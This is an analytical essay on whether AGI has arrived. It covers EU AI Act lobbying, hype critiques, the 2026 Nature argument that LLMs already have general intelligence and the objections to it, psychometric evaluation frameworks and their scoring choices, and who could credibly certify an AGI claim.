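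Attention to future dangers, however, seems to have added to the EU's concerns without displacing present ones. The Act's explanation of systemic risk, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, lists loss of control and self-replicating models alongside discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. On the day the twelve legislators published their letter about very powerful AI, Benifei and Tudorache also proposed making companies disclose the copyrighted material they train on. But the Act's list of risks does not determine how regulators spend their time, so there is still some evidence of distraction in the EU, though it is weak.

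There is much better evidence that AI companies had access to the people writing the rules. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings about AI between January and mid-October 2023, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted 185 with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials had 97 meetings about AI, 84 of them with such groups. OpenAI's lobbyists often demonstrated ChatGPT at their meetings. Altman said the company would leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but later withdrew the threat. Microsoft (2023) sent governments proposed wording that would delete the Council's articles on general-purpose AI and narrow Parliament's definition of a foundation model.

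Talk of AGI probably did not win the companies this access. Industry had already accounted for 56% of such meetings in Parliament from 2019 to 2022, and Google, which had not written the Sparks paper, met senior Commission officials more often than any other company. The idea was also of little use to Microsoft's lobbyists. In the same month that the company's researchers announced sparks of AGI, its lobbyists were urging the Commission to regulate applications rather than the technology.

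Complacency has the least evidence behind it. Todd's worry that disappointed people would stop taking AGI seriously is plausible, but it is a prediction. Frazier and colleagues collected headlines from 2023 and 2024 suggesting that AI had peaked, which show that enthusiasm can fade quickly. But the headlines were about slowing progress, and nothing links them to a failed AGI claim or a weaker law. In March 2024, after a year had passed since the Sparks paper without a catastrophe, the European Parliament still approved the final Act by 523 votes to 46. Complacency would be hard to detect in any case, because when nobody proposes a law, there are no drafts to study.

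### Is talk of AGI hype that serves investors?

The AI Now Institute goes further and argues that AGI talk mainly serves the companies that engage in it. It cites the Sparks paper as one of the claims that AGI is close, and it considers such claims central to how AI companies attract investment. If AGI seems inevitable, a government that slows one company seems only to help another build it first. The institute also thinks talk of AGI changes who counts as an expert. Nurses, for example, know a lot about how AI should enter patient care, but stories about AGI transforming all work present them as bystanders. As evidence that AGI is not close, the institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. That survey dates from early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

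Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain how such promises last. Ordinary hype is short-lived because the product soon arrives or disappoints. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can check it in the present. Since it is also unclear what AGI is and what it would be for, companies can revise the promise after a setback and keep their investors. Venture capital suits this pattern because it funds companies that have no profits yet but might grow enormously. He argues that this makes regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the proper guardians of the future. His paper is theoretical and interprets statements by people who promote AGI. It does not measure how much deep hype has affected investment or policy.

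The theory fits predictions of AGI better than claims that it has arrived. Critics can test a system that someone says is already AGI, whereas they can't yet check a prediction about a distant date. The Sparks paper's claim was harder to check because outsiders never had access to the version of GPT-4 it described. A vague definition of AGI also makes an arrival claim harder to disprove.

Microsoft stood to profit from OpenAI's success, which is a reason to ask for independent tests and to wonder which failures the researchers left out. But a financial motive doesn't make a claim false, and GPT-4's program did draw the unicorn's horn.

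Some people have issued warnings that could cost them or their employers money. The heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, signed the pause letter (Fortune, 2023). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have given OpenAI's competitors time to catch up. Two DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, are better examples, because the pause they asked for would have bound their own employer. The AI Now Institute replies that such warnings help the industry whatever the motive, because they make its products sound powerful and encourage a race with China. That may be true, but a warning that helps the industry can still be correct.

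The two camps wanted much the same thing from the AI Act, which was to make the companies that develop general-purpose models responsible for them. *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023) covers an April 2023 brief in which the AI Now Institute called for duties on these companies. That July, the Future of Life Institute (2023) praised Parliament for giving them most of the responsibility. AI Now was worried about the harm and concentrated power it already saw, while the Future of Life Institute was worried about systems still to come. Legislators could partly satisfy both without deciding whether AGI was near. The final Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, and does not compare it to human beings.

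## The February 2026 argument in Nature that AGI already exists

Microsoft's researchers had called GPT-4 a first step towards more general systems. Three years later, in the Nature article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that by reasonable standards AGI already exists in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin studies machine learning, and Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist. Others had made similar claims. The 2023 Noema essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared the leading models of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

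Nature invited the article as a comment, which is an opinion piece rather than a peer-reviewed study, and no certifier ruled on its conclusion. The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was still in force that month, but only a declaration by OpenAI could trigger it, so the article did not change either company's rights.

### The argument step by step

Chen and colleagues use a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They do not make it more precise, because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They rely instead on clear cases: humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. Their argument has four steps.

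1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence requires breadth (ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance within them). It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking or superintelligence.
3. Current LLMs show this breadth and depth.
4. General intelligence is the best explanation of their performance, as it is when people perform equally well.

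Chen and his co-authors assume the first step and say that Turing would have too. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubts that Turing would have. Turing had a precise idea of universality, but it applied to computing machines, and his 1950 paper on whether machines can think barely uses the word "intelligence". Goldfeder and colleagues, who doubt that humans are general at all, would reject the first step. However, Chen told Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California San Diego, that LLMs have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. That comparison can hold even if "general" is the wrong word for both.

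The second step lowers the bar, mostly for good reasons. No physicist has also mastered law and poetry, and nobody thinks less of human intelligence because an octopus can control eight arms independently. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thinks comparing LLMs with a single person is too generous to them, since they have far more data, memory and energy than anyone. He likens it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. This objection has little force if AGI is defined by what a system can do, but it would matter much more under Chollet's definition, which takes account of what the system started with.

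For the third step, the authors sort the evidence into tiers of increasing difficulty. Their verdicts apply to the models available in early 2026.

| Tier | What it demands | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
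| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not needed, since few humans meet it |

In a Turing test, people converse by text and try to tell a machine from a human. Johnson reports that other researchers at the same university found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the real humans for human. This is good evidence that GPT-4.5 converses fluently. But judges who find a machine more human than people must be relying on poor cues. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus point out in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that much weaker programs have reportedly passed by exploiting gullible judges. The *Nature* argument doesn't depend on the GPT-4.5 result, because conversation is only its lowest tier.

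The argument depends mostly on the expert tier, where the evidence comes largely from tests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that such tests isolate narrow skills and that developers increasingly train models on them or on similar data. They cite a study of medical AI in which models still answered accurately when key information was missing, but became unstable when the test conditions changed slightly. A model that can diagnose a patient without the key information is probably not reasoning from the patient's symptoms.

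Low test scores are a less durable objection. A contributor to Leiter Reports cited accuracy of 2% to 14% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions published in early 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% on the same exam with tools.

### Inference to the best explanation

The fourth step is an inference to the best explanation. Someone who finds muddy footprints in the hall concludes that a person came in from the garden, because no other explanation fits as well. Chen and colleagues note that we judge other people's intelligence from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and think we should judge machines the same way.

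The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, gives the counterexample of a giant look-up table that stores a suitable answer to every possible typed question. Nobody would call the table intelligent, even though it would behave intelligently. This defeats any definition of intelligence based purely on behaviour, but it is a weaker objection to inferring intelligence from behaviour. A table covering every 1,000-character question in a 30-character alphabet would need about 10<sup>1477</sup> entries, while the observable universe has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. No LLM works that way, so the table is not a serious alternative explanation of what LLMs do. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossibly large and says his point is conceptual.

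His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available evidence, including how a system came about. A shopper can usually identify real fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, we know that engineers built LLMs and that a person sitting an exam is using an ordinary human brain.

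To illustrate, suppose 90% of people with broad legal competence pass an exam, and only 1% of people without it do. A competent person is then 90 times as likely to pass as someone who isn't, so a pass is strong evidence of competence. Now suppose that 90% of broadly competent AI systems pass, but so do 50% of narrow systems trained on past papers. A competent system is then only 1.8 times as likely to pass as a narrow one. It would be more than 350 times as likely to pass ten independent tests of this kind, so evidence can accumulate, as Chen and colleagues say. But the tests are unlikely to be independent, because the same training data may help a narrow system pass all of them.

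In a reply in Nature, *AI and the human mind* (2026), Vannacci goes further. He argues that we have no alternative explanation for human cognitive behaviour, whereas the known mechanism of LLMs, statistical prediction of the next piece of text, is enough to explain theirs. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. This standard seems too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained every thought in terms of cells and chemicals, people would still be intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts text also does not explain why it produces a valid proof on one occasion and a flawed one on another. Bergen told Johnson that we do not understand why the effort to build these systems succeeded.

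The inference therefore gives some support to general intelligence, but less than the same performance by a person would.

### Five objections and the authors' answers

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, of which five matter most for judging the arrival claim.

Critics call LLMs "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from training data without understanding and must fail on truly new problems. Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad is good evidence against that prediction. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that LLMs mainly recombined known techniques to solve some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that some of those problems were obscure rather than deep. This was a fair caution in early 2026, but AI has since solved much harder and more famous problems. A better reason for doubt is that success in mathematics,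 where others can check a proof, is weak evidence of ability in fields without clear right answers.

Some researchers hold that intelligence requires a body. The authors reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. The alien is the better example because, as another Daily Nous reader, Will Conner, points out, Hawking had a body. Conner says the real worry is whether a system can adapt to feedback from its surroundings. Daniel Story notes that some human cognitive tasks involve movement, so the alien might not meet the authors' definition. The authors could avoid this problem by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do.

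A body could also matter because a system can learn from having one. A contributor to Leiter Reports described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked LLMs to draw a possum and label its body parts. The models drew the animal well but misplaced the labels, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for example. Another contributor thought this was an engineering problem that developers would probably solve within three years.

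The Nature article concedes that LLMs do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. It compares LLMs to an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers, but only when asked. The comparison supports the article's argument if intelligence means competence. But a contributor to Leiter Reports argues that in a new situation nobody has specified the task, so a general system must be able to decide what is worth doing. Another contributor replies that companies deliberately discourage models from developing their own goals, and that researchers have built agents that set goals for themselves. The oracle would still not be AGI under OpenAI's Charter, which requires systems to be "highly autonomous".

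Memory is a more serious gap. At the time, LLMs could not acquire a lasting skill from experience unless developers trained them further. David Duffy, also commenting on Daily Nous, compares them to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and does not think such deficits rule out general intelligence. That seems right about people, but someone who could not retain anything from training would struggle in most jobs. The same models do not count as AGI under definitions that require lasting memory, such as the one in *A Definition of AGI*.

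The authors also consider the objection that an LLM needs vast amounts of data to learn, while a child can learn a concept from a few examples. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess skill, but it answers the objection only if intelligence is the skill someone ends up with. On Chollet's definition, the master who learned faster is more intelligent.

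A final objection is that LLMs sometimes assert falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. According to the Nature article, this is becoming less common, and humans also have false memories and biases. This reply shows that a generally intelligent system can make mistakes, but not that LLMs' mistakes are like humans'. One Daily Nous reader observes that a philosophy professor can say roughly where his own answers are likely to be weak, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable.

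An experiment that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe supports this worry. People and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same classifications. When the evidence was mixed, however, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the LLMs tended to give confident verdicts even when the material described the evidence as uncertain. The Nature article does not require AGI to think like a human, so a difference in method does not by itself undermine its argument. But it does require depth, which arguably includes recognising when evidence is too thin to support a conclusion.

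### Whether the question makes sense

In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser accuses the Nature article of begging the question. He says we must establish what it would be for AI to have intelligence before we can establish that it does. The article does avoid stipulating a definition, and instead works out the concept from real and imagined cases, including Einstein, aliens and oracles. But someone who thinks intelligence requires goals or understanding will not accept the oracle as a case of it.

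Feser's demand may be too strong, since people use many concepts successfully without being able to define them. A contributor to Leiter Reports, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, gives the example of "game" and imagines aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. People could argue forever about whether that is a game, because the concept developed around other cases. The same may be true of "intelligence" when applied to LLMs.

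P. D. Magnus, also a philosopher, objects in *Turing cycles* (2026) that the *Nature* article slides from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The first term describes an ability, while the second makes people think of superintelligence and film robots such as C-3PO. He says "AGI" arose because ordinary machine learning was marketed as AI, so something more advanced needed another name. That history is doubtful, because Gubrud and Legg came up with the phrase long before the current boom. But Magnus is right about the associations, since many readers of a headline won't make the article's distinction between AGI and superintelligence. He also thinks "human-level intelligence" covers many different abilities, so the answer to the article's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

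### Why the AAAI survey does not settle the matter

The AI Now Institute cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, as evidence that AGI is not close. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, 67% from people based mainly in academia and about 20% from students. According to TechSpot, 76% thought that adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with bodies, for example, so the 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people.

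The survey respondents predicted whether scaling alone would produce AGI, whereas Chen and colleagues assess existing systems. Someone could consistently believe that scaling alone would fail and that developers reached AGI by adding other methods, such as training models through trial and error to solve problems step by step. AAAI published its survey report in March 2025, eleven months before the Nature article.

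Chen and colleagues may not mean the same thing by AGI as Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, which defines it as machines that can learn as effectively as humans or better. By that standard, needing far more examples than a child does would count heavily against an LLM, but Chen and colleagues say it does not matter.

The survey is still in tension with the conclusion that AGI already exists. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Many of these researchers would probably have denied that LLMs were close to AGI. However, the survey shows what a sample of researchers expected in early 2025, not what models could do a year later.

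### What policy would follow if the authors were right

Chen and colleagues say that recognising AGI matters for policy and risk. Johnson reports that they consider responsible design and shared governance urgent because AI systems are becoming more autonomous. Bergen adds that our poor understanding of how LLMs acquired their abilities matters more as those abilities grow. Growing autonomy and poor understanding are good reasons to fund research and oversight, but neither depends on whether the systems are AGI, and Chen and colleagues say that autonomy is not part of intelligence.

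The Nature article's definition makes it easier to show that AGI has arrived, but makes that conclusion less useful to governments. A question-answering system that never acts, cannot learn from its work and sometimes invents facts could meet it. Officials deciding whether to restrict such a system would still need to know whether it could help someone make a weapon. Before deciding whether to expand unemployment support, they would need to know whether employers could rely on it and what it cost. The conclusion also wouldn't settle whether AI deserves legal rights, since a system can be generally intelligent without being conscious.

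Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in May 2025, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, that a company's declaration of AGI should not change what policymakers do. They distinguish capability, which belongs to a system, from power, which depends on what people allow it to do. An AI might know enough to do a medical researcher's job, but it could not do it if society refused to let it run experiments on people. Rules about power can apply to any system, whether or not it is AGI.

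They also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity and computers did. That forecast is less secure than their distinction between capability and power, because AI might spread faster than earlier technologies. They accept that AI could speed up its own development without limit and want early warning if it starts to, but they point out that definitions of AGI do not test for this. A government could therefore need to act before anyone has shown that AGI exists, or have no new reason to act once someone has.

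Some measures do require a decision on whether AGI has arrived. TechSpot reports that 82% of respondents to the AAAI survey favoured public ownership of AGI. A law requiring this would have to specify which systems it covers and from what date. The Nature article would be of limited help, because it treats any exact threshold as arbitrary. A legislature could still choose one, as it does with voting ages, but that would be a political choice that the article's evidence cannot settle.

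Accepting the conclusion could also lead officials to trust AI too much, which is the main practical worry of Quattrociocchi and colleagues. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher, gives a relevant example on his blog, where he says law professors have found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to training on written opinions, which often leave out a judge's real reasons. One of his readers replied that this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. That reply may defend the claim that AGI has arrived, but people could still lose cases because a court relied on the model.

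## Tests of human-level cognition, and who would certify the result

Chen and colleagues deliberately left the threshold for AGI vague. Other researchers have tried to make it precise enough to test by adapting the methods psychologists use to measure people's abilities. A group of 33 authors published one such proposal in October 2025, and Google DeepMind published another in March 2026. A different kind of framework, also from 2026, grades definitions of AGI instead of AI systems and records who has the power to apply those definitions.

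### Ten domains and a score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, led by Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, assigns 10 points to each of ten domains and requires a system to earn all 100 to count as AGI. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups mental abilities by which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists developed the theory from about a century of test results, and most major intelligence tests now draw on it. One standard version lists 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and his co-authors left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell.

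| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the causes of the Thirty Years' War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition-level geometry problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Watch a film and answer questions about it | 2 | 4 |
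| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story from two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to its rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do sums quickly; react to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. Science, for example, is worth two of the ten points for general knowledge. A model earns one point for top marks in one of physics, chemistry or biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for university credit, and two points for top marks in at least two. A third subject adds no points because the test is meant to measure solid general knowledge, not encyclopedic knowledge.

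Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker must find the rule behind a pattern to complete it, are worth four points. Hendrycks and his co-authors keep two private sets of these puzzles and present them both as pictures and in words. In each format, a model gets one point for reaching the 50th percentile of people and two for reaching the 90th.

The tests of long-term memory have stricter conditions. In one, the tester gives the system a new 3,000-word story, followed by 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks about the plot in a new session with no internet access.

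GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, got no points for storing long-term memories. Keeping a very long document or conversation in view looks like memory, but *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) calls this impractical over weeks or months. (Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition.) GPT-5 also got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts and none for visual reasoning. It was fast at reading, writing and arithmetic but slow at tasks involving sound, images or a mouse.

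The 57% applies only to GPT-5. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although several stronger models had come out. Todd expected a later model, GPT-5.4, to do better with a good harness, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100%.

A perfect score represents someone who is highly proficient in everything tested, a much higher standard than having a degree. Nine people in ten would lose points on Raven's puzzles alone, because full marks require the 90th percentile. The phrase "well-educated adult" therefore makes the standard sound easier to meet than it is, and GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean it had 57% of a person's ability.

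### What an average hides

The total score is the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives a lower total when the scores are uneven. A system that scores 100% in eight domains and 0% in the other two has an arithmetic mean of 80% but a geometric mean of 0%, because a single zero makes the product zero.

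| Domain scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in all ten | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% in eight, 0% in two | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% in eight, 10% in two | 82% | 63% | 10% |
| 100% in nine, 50% in one | 95% | 93% | 50% |

The arithmetic mean is a good measure of how much of the test a model has mastered, and so of how much it has improved on the last model. It also suits a user whose tasks each need only one ability, since that user can give the tasks the model can't do to someone else. The geometric mean is better for judging work that needs all ten abilities at once. For example, a system that can reason but cannot remember its instructions will make little progress on a month-long project.

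The lowest domain score shows whether a system matches people in every domain, which neither mean does. All three measures agree at 100%, so the choice between them doesn't affect the strict definition, but it matters if someone accepts a lower threshold. Khoja and Hiscott report Khoja's estimate of a 50% chance that a publicly released model will score above 95% by the end of 2028. A model could exceed 95% with barely half marks for long-term memory.

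*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies several kinds of mean to the published scores and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, its geometric mean would ordinarily be zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The result depends heavily on that number, and using 1% instead would have produced about 39%.

His preferred measure averages over a range of means, from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. He points out that this is closer to the model's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles. This is weak support for his measure, because the puzzles mostly test one kind of reasoning and two percentages on different scales can be close by chance.

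The equal weights are also a choice. Long-term memory takes up two of the ten domains. If it were one domain and all nine were weighted equally, GPT-5's score would rise to about 61%. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable and recommends publishing the full profile alongside the total. Its example is a system that scores 90% overall but would be severely limited in practice because it has no long-term memory.

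### DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues' framework describes how a system compares with people in each of ten faculties, without combining the results into a total. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several basic faculties together.

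The list overlaps with the one Hendrycks and his co-authors use but differs in emphasis. General knowledge is part of memory instead of a domain of its own. Speed is measured separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking, is a full faculty and covers the overconfidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues found in LLMs.

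Evaluators would first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that developers have not seen and that an independent third party has audited. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty.

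Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is below the median in any of the ten faculties to struggle with at least some real-world work. A system above the median in all ten should do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions, since no sample captures everything people can do.

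Most people would not score above the median in all ten faculties. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would. The real share must be higher, because mental abilities are correlated. A system that passed would therefore be more consistent than a typical adult, and a system that narrowly failed in one faculty might still have a better profile than most people in the sample.

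The tools in a system's harness also make it harder to tell which ability a test measures. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. But if a system looks up historical dates on the internet, its answers show that it can search, not that it remembers. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fair, but the test still measures search instead of memory. Evaluators will have to decide which tools to allow in each test, and a published profile should state what they decided.

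Burnell and colleagues published only hypothetical profiles, with no scores for real systems, and they say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Until those tests exist, the framework can show what evidence a claim that AGI has arrived would need, but it cannot settle the claim. The framework also covers only what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues treat a system's tendency to take risks, for example, as a separate subject, and they want anyone deploying a system to also test it on the actual job.

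### Whether human tests work on machines

Psychologists have spent decades checking what their tests measure in people, but Aguilera Briones points out that this work does not automatically apply to AI. A standard procedure lets two testers get the same result, but it does not ensure that the result means the same thing for a machine as for a person.

Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models in 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's puzzles when given the puzzles as text instead of images. In a similar set of puzzles, enlarging the grid made models do much worse, although the logic was identical and a person would hardly have noticed the change. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' main weakness was in seeing, not reasoning. That is plausible, but it also means that a test that has long measured reasoning in people was partly measuring how well the models could see.

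Human tests also rely on the correlation between abilities that psychologists call general intelligence. A single common factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, which makes even a short test informative about a person. In Krakauer's similar analysis of AI models, the common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to build models that specialise in reasoning. These samples are tiny, and part of the correlation arises because newer models are better at everything. If the trend is real, though, success on a few tests has become weaker evidence about a model's untested abilities.

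There are two good replies. Hendrycks and colleagues test dozens of narrow abilities directly rather than assuming that success at one implies success at another. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system achieves, not how, so they do not need it to think as people do. Both replies work best when a system fails a test. A system that cannot do something most adults find easy does not match human generality, whatever the cause. A pass is harder to interpret because people may have abilities that no test covers. For this reason, Todd suspects that even a score of 100% on the ten domains would not be enough for AGI.

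### When tests become training targets

Once a test matters, developers have a reason to train for it. Hawkins describes developers building datasets aimed at a particular benchmark. These datasets exclude the exact questions but still defeat the benchmark's purpose. Psychologists rarely face this problem on the same scale, because few people spend years practising for an intelligence test.

*A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks instead of fixed sets of questions. A high score on a named dataset usually counts only if the model can also answer rephrased or similar questions, and testers can switch to better tests as they appear. This makes the definition harder to game but its results harder to compare. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that different people may grade the same system differently, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. That is fine for a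 public debate, but it would be a poor basis for a law with a 95% threshold if one grader gave a system 94% and another gave it 96%.

Private questions are the main alternative, and Burnell and colleagues prefer them. However, outsiders cannot check the questions. The questions also tend not to stay private, because sending them to a model on a developer's own servers reveals them to the developer.

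Hawkins would rather test whole pieces of work in conditions the training data did not cover. He proposes removing a subject from all the training text in one language, then asking the system to write a textbook on it in that language. He also proposes a simulated office job in which the manual's rules occasionally conflict, so that the right response is to ask for more information or refer the case to a manager. The simulation would show whether a system notices when it should not decide, but it would cost far more than a multiple-choice test, and success at one office job would not show that a system is general.

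### Grading the definitions

Aguilera Briones starts from a different problem, which is that better tests cannot settle a dispute between people who are using different definitions. His Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI) grades each definition by how well it would serve for deciding publicly whether a system qualifies. A low grade does not mean that the definition is wrong about intelligence. There are five criteria, each with three possible grades:

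- **Testability:** could independent evaluators apply the definition and agree on the result?
- **Generality:** does it require ability in many different fields, without letting the claimant choose them afterwards?
- **Autonomy:** does it state whether a system must set its own goals, or whether answering prompts is enough?
- **Standard of comparison:** does it specify which people, or what other standard, the system has to match?
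- **Stability:** will the same rule mean the same thing in a few years, with a record of any changes?

| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
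| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

He does not add up the grades, because a total would hide the differences between them. Some grades are debatable. For example, the ten-domain definition gets a "high" for testability because it builds on standard human tests, even though the paper proposing it expects graders to disagree.

The grades come with an audit of who controls each definition. The audit records who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the decision, and who can revise the definition. The audit finds that OpenAI wrote the definition in its Charter and could benefit from either verdict. The Charter names no certifier, outsiders cannot appeal, and the company has not disclosed how it would revise the definition. For the ten-domain definition,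 the audit finds no documented financial stake in a verdict, but the same people adapted the tests, set the weights and graded the models.

The arrival claim discussed earlier, which compared AI with a well-educated adult, could be certified only under a task-performance definition, and only if the chosen tasks were broad enough. The systems did not meet the ten-domain definition because of gaps in memory. They did not meet Chollet's either, since the best entry in a 2025 competition solved just 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. On DeepMind's levels, they ranked as "Emerging AGI". The economic definition could not be applied without evidence on how many jobs AI could take over. These assessments do not cover the models of late 2026.

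Aguilera Briones chose the cases and graded them alone. He also wrote the task-performance definition himself by combining common phrases, which probably explains some of its low grades. An actual definition of that kind could score better by naming its tasks and comparison group in advance. He checked his conclusion by regrouping the definitions, but he devised that grouping too. He discloses that he would benefit professionally if institutions adopted the framework. For now, the audit is more useful than the grades because anyone can check who wrote a definition and who may change it.

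### Who could certify AGI

A test produces a score or a profile, and someone then has to decide whether that result meets the definition of AGI. The decision may trigger payments or bring a law into force.

| Certifier | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the system best | Gains or loses from the verdict |
| Contract panel | Binds the companies that agreed to it | Outsiders cannot inspect its terms or appeal |
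| Independent scientific body | Can publish its methods and answer critics | Depends on developers for access |
| Public agency | Can have legal power to demand evidence | Open to political pressure |

Companies should supply evidence to a certifier, but they are badly placed to be the certifier themselves. Developers have access to training data and unreleased versions of their models that outsiders never see. But as Aguilera Briones observes, announcing AGI can help a company raise money, while denying it can postpone regulation. Suppliers also have an interest in the result. When Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

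A panel set up by contract can work for the companies that created it, because its decision affects them, but it has no such standing with anyone else. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 lost its announced role within months, and workers or governments relying on its decision would have had no say in the change.

Independent scientific bodies are better suited to settling what a system can do. One example is ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's puzzles. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with a human baseline and gives results from more than one harness. But such a body usually designs the test as well as running it, and its members have reputations and theories to defend. Forrester complains that Marcus, who co-wrote the ten-domain definition, argued against Huang using other criteria, some of them closer to superintelligence. Whether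 or not the complaint is fair, a certifier should set its criteria before it sees the results, and the people who write the test should not be the ones who apply it.

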